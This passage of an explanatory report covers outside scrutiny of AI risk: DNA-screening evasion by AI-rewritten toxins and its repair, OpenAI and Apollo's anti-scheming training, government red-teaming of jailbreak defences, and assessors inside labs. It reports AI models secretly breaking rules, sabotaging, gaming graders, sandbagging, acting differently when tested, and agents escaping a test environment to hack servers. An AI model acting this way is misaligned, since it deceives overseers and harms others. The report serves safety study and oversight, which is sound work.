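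Others have proposed arrangements that would depend less on one company and one agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 60 people from the AI and nuclear fields, includes regular channels between government, developers, national laboratories and outside experts among its policy options. It found that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations and that policymakers often don't understand current models. Participants also discussed what the AI field can learn from the nuclear age and how AI tools might reduce nuclear risks.

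*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standing forum in which AI companies and outside security experts would jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Such a forum could give more companies access to expert advice, but its members would still need security clearances to examine the evidence behind a classifier like Anthropic's.

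## The Paraphrase Project: repairing DNA-order screening before publication

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software as a safeguard. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project found that AI tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that this software might not recognise them. The finding could help someone do harm, and the researchers published it two years later, once screening companies had repaired the weakness. Much of the knowledge behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier could also help someone do harm, but the US government keeps it secret.

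### How companies screen orders

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. A gene spells out this order in DNA, using three letters, or nucleotides, for each amino acid. A scientist who wants to study a protein can send its gene sequence to a company such as Twist Bioscience and receive the DNA within days.

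Before making the DNA, the company checks who the customer is and runs the sequence through screening software. Most programs look for the closest match in a database (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, *Beyond sequence similarity*, 2026). If that match is a known "sequence of concern", usually from a toxin or a controlled pathogen, the program flags the order for an expert to review. Otherwise the company can go ahead. Government databases don't list dangerous genes by sequence, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, so companies have compiled a shared database through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries.

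Screening companies have had to adapt to disguised genes before. Several three-letter groups of DNA can stand for the same amino acid, so two genes can look different and produce the same protein. Biologists began rewriting genes this way for ordinary reasons, such as getting bacteria to make a protein more efficiently. Companies that compared only DNA then had to start comparing proteins as well, as Tessa Alexanian recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast. She is technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

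AI design tools can take a protein's shape and generate new amino acid sequences that should fold into roughly the same shape. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Researchers use these tools to develop medicines and industrial enzymes, but a paraphrased toxin may have no close match in a screening database.

Companies can't solve this by adding every possible paraphrase to the database. A typical protein has about 300 amino acids, which allows 20³⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁹⁰, sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Very few of these sequences would produce a working protein, but nobody has a list of the ones that would.

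### From a workshop example to a repair

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening software would miss it. Wittmann digitally generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two large DNA makers, ran the variants through their screening software, which let them pass. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023.

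Microsoft showed the report to a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them called it the first "zero-day" in AI and biosecurity, a computing term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's security staff and followed the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure.

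The team first had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal worked on the repair at RTX BBN Technologies, a research company that makes screening software. He and his colleagues reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be included, because keeping the finding from them would achieve little. The 12 people who signed the paper came from Microsoft, IBBIS, the two DNA makers and three makers of screening software, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham was the only one who worked at a university.

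Wittmann said on the podcast that the major screening platforms had a first repair within a week or two. But software adjusted to catch rewritten ricin might miss other rewritten proteins, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins. Sixty-two were toxins, mostly ones that governments already control, and 10 came from viruses. The team added the viral proteins because they often have several functions and can tolerate fewer changes to their structure, so the AI tools might handle them differently.

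This work took ten months and was confidential throughout, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. In about July 2024, the team told IGSC members about the weakness and where to get the updated software. It published a preprint that December, leaving out many details, and the final paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data gave OpenAI 90 days before they published. Microsoft's team waited about 14 months between its first report and the preprint. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI could change its own service, while the DNA companies were separate businesses that used several different screening programs. But the repair took less time than working out what the team could responsibly publish, which Wittmann said took most of the two years.

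Keeping the weakness secret was risky because the design tools were freely available, so someone else could have found it at any time. IGSC members outside the project did not hear about it until the summer of 2024. An earlier warning would have let them look harder at unusual orders, but it would also have told many more people about the weakness while their software still had it. Since the team knew of no one exploiting it, the delay seems reasonable.

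### Detection before and after

For the larger test, the team generated 76,080 variants, or more than 1,000 for each protein, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The researchers used another AI program to predict each variant's shape rather than making any of the proteins. They scored the variants on how closely the predicted shape matched the original and on the program's confidence in its prediction. Variants that scored high on both were the most likely to work, so they were the most important for screening software to catch.

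The team tested four screening programs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the programs flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their natural forms but missed many of the rewritten ones. The programs also differed widely, and Wittmann said that before the repairs, some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired programs caught an average of 97% of those variants.

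To succeed, an attacker needs a variant that both gets past the software and works, and the buyer also has to pass the company's customer checks, so the remaining 3% is not the attacker's chance of success. Attackers could test texts against OpenAI's GPT-2 detector at home until one passed, but a person who orders one suspicious gene after another gives the company a reason to investigate.

A high detection rate can come with many false alarms, so the team also tested the software on harmless proteins, including some that the team had rewritten with the same AI tools. The 97% average doesn't include those results.

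Microsoft says that companies around the world have adopted the repairs, but doesn't say how many. Screening is voluntary in the United States, and some companies sell benchtop machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for a US law that would require every provider to screen orders and keep records of them. Without such a law, a buyer could get around the repairs by finding a company that doesn't screen.

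### Would the rewritten proteins work?

Several outside scientists welcomed the project when the Science paper came out, but Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University saw an important limitation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, he pointed out that the team had not considered whether anyone could make the variants. Producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and many of the designs might be impractical.

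Computer predictions can be wrong in either direction. A variant with the right predicted shape may do nothing, and then the software's failure to catch it doesn't matter. A variant with a poor score may still work, and the 97% figure doesn't cover such variants. Only laboratory tests can show how common each mistake is, but testing toxins would mean making new ones.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, got round this by using AI tools to rewrite harmless stand-in proteins, which they then tested in the laboratory. The results suggest that the tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works but looks different enough to get past the repaired software. The more a tool changes a protein, the less likely the protein is to work.

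These reassuring results don't show that the original weakness was harmless. The comparison was with repaired software, and a company using the old version might miss a variant that had changed much less. Toxins may also tolerate rewriting better or worse than the stand-ins did. Wittmann worked on both studies, so the laboratory results are not a fully independent check on his earlier work.

### Orders in fragments

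A buyer could also order a gene in short pieces and join them later. Short pieces are harder to screen because they give the software less to compare. In its 2024 screening framework, the US government asked for software that could detect dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides, enough to encode 66 amino acids, and recommended lowering that length to 50 by October 2026.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, published in July, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the repaired software on fragments. They took 5,505 sequences from the earlier project, including rewritten variants and some natural originals, and cut each into overlapping pieces of eight lengths, from 25 to 200 nucleotides. This produced about 700,000 pieces. They did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. Each of the four programs received all the pieces of one sequence, at one length, as a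 single order. They counted a sequence as flagged if the program flagged at least one piece.

The test set had over five times as many dangerous sequences as harmless ones, so a program that flagged everything would have been right 84% of the time. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which takes account of both kinds of mistake:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

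Here *TP* is the number of dangerous sequences the program flags and *FN* the number it misses. *TN* is the number of harmless sequences it passes and *FP* the number it wrongly flags. A perfect program scores 1, one that guesses at random scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

Suppose that a program screens 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences. If it flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones, its MCC is (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) ÷ 10,000, or 0.8. The table compares this with three other imaginary programs:

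| Dangerous sequences flagged, out of 100 | Harmless sequences flagged, out of 100 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore belong to a program that misses most dangerous sequences or to one that wrongly flags most harmless ones.

Two of the four real programs did about as well on pieces of roughly 50 nucleotides as they had on whole genes. The third missed many dangerous sequences, especially when the pieces were short, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of these last two did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8. At 25 nucleotides, some programs flagged nothing, which leaves their MCC undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

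False alarms are a particular problem with fragments because each harmless gene gives the software many chances to make a mistake. A gene for a protein of 300 amino acids has 900 nucleotides, which the researchers' method would cut into 35 overlapping pieces of 50. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 30% of harmless genes of this length:

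1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.30

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that screening is still likely to flag an order from someone who both rewrites and fragments a gene. Their method limits this conclusion. They used only variants that at least three of the four programs had caught as whole genes, so the results don't cover fragments of variants the software had missed. The variants also came from the original project, so they don't reflect any later improvement in design tools. And every program received all the pieces of a gene together, which might not happen if a buyer split an order. The signatories of the open letter want companies to keep records partly so that investigators can trace sequences that would not look dangerous on their own.

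The paper identifies the four programs only by number. This may have persuaded their makers to take part, and it avoids telling attackers which one is weakest. But it also prevents DNA companies from using the published scores to choose the best program, even though the researchers describe the wide range of scores as a risk.

### How long screening by likeness will last

The repaired programs still depend on some resemblance between a rewritten protein and a natural one. In the fragment study, they flagged fewer pieces as the resemblance fell. Wittmann and colleagues expect existing software to become ineffective if design tools become able to produce working proteins that look almost nothing like natural ones, which they think current tools largely cannot do. *Beyond sequence similarity*, which came out two months earlier and shares several authors, sounds more urgent. It points out that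 AI tools can already design working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones.

The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because a protein can differ substantially from any natural one and still resemble one enough for the repaired software to detect it. They also both predict that protein design will gradually undermine screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a different screening system, predicts the same.

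Abel and colleagues propose that software should also try to predict what a protein does. Predicting the function of any possible protein is very hard, but a screening company needs to answer only a narrower question, such as whether it can rule out a particular kind of toxin. A small model trained for this one task could clear the order, flag it as probably dangerous, or return an inconclusive result. An expert would review any order that was flagged or inconclusive.

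They suggest starting with toxins that damage cells, because scientists understand fairly well how the structure of these toxins relates to their effects. The proteins that viruses use to enter cells could come next. Abel and colleagues argue that the project is feasible because a protein must meet strict physical and chemical requirements to work. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work. A model could learn these requirements and recognise a dangerous protein that resembles no known one.

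Using a separate model for every danger could cause too many false alarms. If a company ran 100 such models and each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless orders, together they could flag nearly 10% of those orders. Short fragments are even harder to screen, because software can predict how a long sequence will fold and compare the result with known toxins, but it can't do this for a fragment of 50 nucleotides on its own. Wittmann and colleagues don't know whether anyone can predict the function of such a fragment, and they think companies would probably also have to look at the customer and at other orders. As of July 2026, no screening software that predicts function or considers customers and other orders in this way was ready for routine use.

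Training these models would also produce dangerous data, such as lists of the changes that leave a toxin working. Abel and colleagues want only the models' developers to see these lists, under secure conditions. Trusted DNA companies would get the finished models, and everyone else would send sequences to a screening service. A company could then check orders without seeing the model's training examples.

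### Managed access to the findings

Microsoft's team already had data of this kind, and experts gave it conflicting advice about how much to publish. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could check and extend the work, while others thought any detail might help an attacker. When the team submitted its paper to Science, the reviewers asked for some of the material it had withheld.

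The team settled on managed access, run by IBBIS. The published paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, presents the main methods and results, and researchers can apply for the rest. Alexanian said that the team asked of each item how much publishing it would add to the risk, given that the design tools were already public. This allowed the team to publish much more than it had in the preprint. It sorted the remaining material into three tiers:

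| Material | Why the team withheld it |
|---|---|
| Rewritten protein sequences | An attacker would not have to generate them |
| The same sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | An attacker would also learn which ones got through |
| The team's computer code | An attacker would have the whole process ready to run |

Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Before receiving anything, approved applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian wants the rules to exclude only a few people. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why, and IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons so that they can respond.

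IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and if it closes, another trusted organisation will take over the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment, modelled on Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, to pay for storing the data and reviewing requests indefinitely. To Microsoft's knowledge, Science was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for dangerous findings.

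Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appears to have published how many people have applied for the data or how many have received it, so it is hard to judge whether access is as easy as Alexanian hopes or whether the committee turns away many legitimate researchers.

IBBIS is more independent than Microsoft would be if Microsoft reviewed the requests itself, as OpenAI did when it chose its GPT-2 partners. But IBBIS isn't a complete outsider, because Alexanian is an author of the Science paper and Microsoft funded the scheme. Publishing the number of requests and the reasons for any refusals would help outsiders judge whether the committee treats critics of the work fairly.

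Any application process slows replication, which matters here because the results go out of date. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who also chairs the IGSC, wants someone to repeat the study every six months with current design tools. So far, the main follow-up on the screening software has come from the original team. All 12 people who wrote the Science paper also wrote the fragment study, with one new colleague. Some of them work for RTX BBN, Battelle and Aclid, which make the kind of software they were helping to assess. The fragment data are also available only through IBBIS.

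Still, managed access makes replication easier than the preprint did, since the preprint left out the sensitive details and outside researchers could not apply for them. Ordinary open publication was never the likely alternative. A team that doesn't want to wait can also generate its own variants with public tools, but it would be testing different sequences and could not directly compare its results with the original results.

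Managed access to findings differs from managed access to the AI tools themselves, which NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends basing the level of access on a tool's risk and verifying that users are legitimate. It sees managed access partly as a basis for overseeing how people use a tool, which is possible when the developer keeps the tool on its own servers. IBBIS hands over copies of data and code, so it must then rely on the agreement, much as Meta relied on its licence when it sent out LLaMA's weights.

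A leak from IBBIS would probably matter less than a leak of a powerful new design tool, because a skilled person can already recreate much of the material with public software. Some of it should also become less dangerous as companies replace their old screening programs, since a record of which variants got past those programs will then be of little use to an attacker. Developers can still use the record to test new software.

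## Outside institutes test safeguards before release, 2025

The makers of DNA-screening software fixed the weakness before most people heard about it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also let outsiders test safeguards that the companies were still changing. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI models for deception, on training models not to act deceptively. Both companies worked with two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, on defences against misuse. The companies described this work in September 2025.

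### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. It is hard to judge whether training against scheming has worked, because a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it better can both pass the same tests.

Current models don't carry out long, coherent secret plans, so the researchers counted simpler "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For instance, a model might break a rule to finish a job and leave this out of its report.

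To reduce these actions, the researchers used deliberative alignment, a technique in which a model learns written principles and reasons about them before it acts. The principles, which fit on one page, forbid covert action and strategic deception and require the model to treat doubtful cases as forbidden. If the model can't complete a task within the principles, it should openly refuse.

In the main training tasks, the model had a job to do and a rule to follow, but it could not finish the job without breaking the rule. The ordinary versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often broke it secretly. A model could get full marks on these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical ones that it could complete honestly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk he gave as Apollo's head, describes the training in four steps:

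1. The researchers gave the model the principles along with each task, and recorded its reasoning and actions.
2. They kept only the records in which the model avoided covert action and reasoned from the principles.
3. They trained the model on these records but removed the principles from the prompt, so that it had to learn to recall them.
4. They trained it further by reward, judging only what it did and never what it wrote in its reasoning.

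The restriction in the last step matters because a model rewarded for honest-sounding reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it then does. Hobbhahn acknowledged that the third step still puts some of this pressure on the reasoning.

### What Apollo saw and measured

OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo built training tasks and led the evaluation. Apollo also got rate-limited access to o3 and o4-mini's hidden "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This access lasted about six months, compared with about a week for the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

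The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 scenarios. Different people had built these with different methods, and they covered behaviour that was absent from the training tasks, such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold:

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
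| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These counts are conservative. A model sometimes takes a suspicious action because it is confused, so the researchers counted an action only if the model's reasoning showed a clear intention to deceive. About six people spent several full days reading the flagged reasoning. The longest example was about as long as *Macbeth*, and the reasoning was hard to follow, with words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" used in odd ways.

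This count could miss deception when the model doesn't write down its intention, so it would have fallen even if the training had only made o3 less likely to state its intention in its reasoning. But Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double every number, which suggests that suspicious actions also fell sharply, regardless of what the model wrote.

The models still failed occasionally. Sometimes they ignored the principles, and sometimes they cited them and lied anyway. In rare cases, a model invented a principle that required it to lie.

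Apollo and OpenAI also tried to break the safeguard. They trained o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 secretly in simulated scenarios, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Afterwards, the model sabotaged GPT-5 much less often, and when it did, it tended to announce it, in some cases by emailing people. But the researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 secretly.

In another test, they took a model that had received the anti-scheming training and trained it further in coding, using more than 100 times as much computing power. Its covert-action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate of almost 9% before the anti-scheming training. This is encouraging, since companies and their customers often train a model further after its safety training.

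The result on ordinary conversations was weaker. OpenAI has an internal test for deception in realistic ChatGPT use, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code. Anti-scheming training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the thirtyfold fall. It said it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

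### When a model recognises the test

One possible reason is that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. A model could do well on all 26 evaluations either by learning never to deceive people or by learning to behave honestly whenever a situation looks like a test of honesty. In the second case, it might still deceive people elsewhere.

Before the training, o3 wrote that it was probably in a test in about 2% of cases. Afterwards, both models did so in about 5%. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of the extra 3%, and recognising the test stopped it each time, its covert-action rate would have fallen only from 13% to 10%, not to 0.4%. O3's written recognition of tests therefore can't explain most of the fall.

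A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written statements as only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Researchers can ask a model afterwards whether a transcript looks like a test, as *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) did. But the question may make the model suspicious, so its answer doesn't establish whether it recognised a test at the time.

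Apollo and OpenAI edited the models' reasoning to examine how recognising a test affected their behaviour. In examples where a model had recognised a test, they removed the recognition and let the model continue, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted a statement that this was a test into reasoning without one, the rate fell from 24% to 18%.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers themselves changed the models' recognition that they were being tested. It shows that thinking about tests makes models behave better, so models probably deceive people more often in ordinary use than evaluations suggest. But models still acted covertly 18% of the time after the researchers had effectively told them they were in a test.

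Recognition rose much more during training that had nothing to do with scheming. In an internal OpenAI training run meant only to improve a model's abilities, it went from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out soon after the study, recognised Apollo's tests in 54% of cases on the strictest measure. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the model's scores. He expects more realistic tests to help for a while, until better models recognise those too.

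### How later studies changed the picture

The 2025 training started from models that rarely mentioned being tested, which Hobbhahn called the easy case. A model that already recognises most tests might reason that it is being trained not to scheme, give the expected answer and get rewarded for it. Apollo and OpenAI reported some evidence of this in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reported that the 2025 training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware during training of its graders, the automated processes that score its answers. The thirtyfold fall is therefore a poor guide to what the same method would do for a newer model.

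Højmark and colleagues also studied the problem without putting clues in the prompt. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the reverse was true. They then gave both copies a coding task that neither could finish without breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

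| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well. This shows how a model could get an excellent score on a safety test and still behave badly where it predicts that no one will check. These were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so the result doesn't show that the models from the 2025 study would do the same. An outside tester who could only send prompts could not have run the experiment, because it required training the model.

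Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compared o3 before safety training with the released version. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, it reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of cases before and 2.7% after, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether it would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

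Even with the good result, the model may have learned to act honestly for the right reasons, or it may still think about graders without writing it down. OpenAI said it was working on ways to tell these apart. The same difficulty affects Apollo's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Forkast reports that the model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop would be good news only if the model had become less aware of tests, rather than just mentioning them less.

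OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company stopped using an anti-scheming evaluation in its checks on whether a monitor can understand a model's reasoning. The monitor and the program that graded its answers did not match, and OpenAI planned to build a better version of the evaluation. These checks matter to anyone who wants to repeat the 2025 study, because its results depended on people reading and trusting the models' reasoning.

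### Government testers and misuse

UK AISI and CAISI worked on safeguards against people who misuse a model, where the tester's job is to think like an attacker. Both companies gave them much more than a customer would get:

| | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in development | Prototypes | Several early versions of its classifiers |
| Models with less protection | Helpful-only versions | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
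| Information about the safeguards at work | The reasoning of its safety monitors | The classifiers' scores |
| Internal documents | Its policy on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |

CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version in July 2025. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

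CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. They immediately told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day. People who knew only conventional software, or only AI models, might have missed the combination.

In May, OpenAI asked UK AISI to attack its defences against biological misuse before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests instead of just one. OpenAI strengthened the defences after each round, and the institute tried again. They met about once a week.

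UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described flaws in the product around the model that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering a check. OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's settings. In response to other reports, it retrained its classifiers or changed how it enforced its rules. It did not say how long these repairs took.

The institutes found similar weaknesses in the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that misled the classifiers with false information, and others that disguised harmful requests or split them into harmless-looking parts. The testers also built a program that gradually improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak.

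Anthropic patched some of these flaws directly. For one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguard instead, because a patch for that single attack would not have stopped similar ones. Testers who know the design and can work on it for months are more likely than a customer who reports one successful prompt to find out why a whole group of attacks succeeds. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took, and when it published, it was still using the program's latest jailbreak to improve its defences.

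### How much the repairs proved

By the end of the work with OpenAI, UK AISI thought the biological safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks that got past all of them, but this took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, whereas real attackers would probably lose their accounts before they finished. They could, however, open new ones.

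The institutes found flaws and the companies fixed some of them, but neither company published how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs, so readers can't calculate how much safer the products became. The anti-scheming study gives much better data, but its results are harder to interpret. When a jailbreak gets past a filter, the filter has clearly failed, but a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

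A filter can also fail again when the company launches a new model or has to block a different kind of misuse. In 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

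OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the last fix. After a year of close cooperation, OpenAI still did not have a filter that could withstand expert attacks for a day, though this does not undo the 2025 improvements, which concerned biology.

### What each tester could demand, see and publish

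None of the three organisations could require a company to give it access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with both companies voluntary, and OpenAI uses the same word for its agreement with CAISI. A government institute could gain stronger powers through legislation. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, and that this should strengthen CAISI. Apollo has to rely on contracts, including its current one to work inside OpenAI.

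Apollo examined the models' behaviour in depth but saw less of how OpenAI had made them. One experimental OpenAI model often began a task by searching for the file used to grade it. Hobbhahn suspected that its training had accidentally rewarded this, but he didn't know how OpenAI had set up the training. The institutes saw the design of the safeguards, and their staff could draw on government expertise in intelligence and national security, as Anthropic had done for its nuclear classifier.

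Apollo published the most about its project. With OpenAI, it released a paper and full sample transcripts, including embarrassing ones in which the models lied. The institutes could not publish working jailbreaks as freely, but they said little about the results even in general terms. The companies chose which flaws the public heard about, because UK AISI's statement is only a few paragraphs long and CAISI's, on the website of its parent agency, NIST, refers readers to the companies' posts.

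UK AISI has since become more outspoken. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cyber evaluations, and in October it described how it had tightened security for such tests.

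## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down while their safety measures caught up. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

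Government institutes had mostly tested OpenAI's safeguards around product launches, but that summer's main incident happened before any launch. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testers who see only finished products can't investigate an incident like this.

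OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the attack. Three of them had two days on site at first, and two more invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers could have read more of the evidence themselves if they had had more time on site.

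### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic acted on its own pledge by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture stayed off limits.

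Publication terms had been harder to settle. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

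Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

Only METR is in the third tier, so most of Anthropic's outside evaluators don't have employee-level access either. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

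A separate METR project at Anthropic shows what assessors can learn with deep access, and how much of the result a company can keep from readers. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, also with a lot of uncertainty.

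METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. This finding required access to unpublished material.

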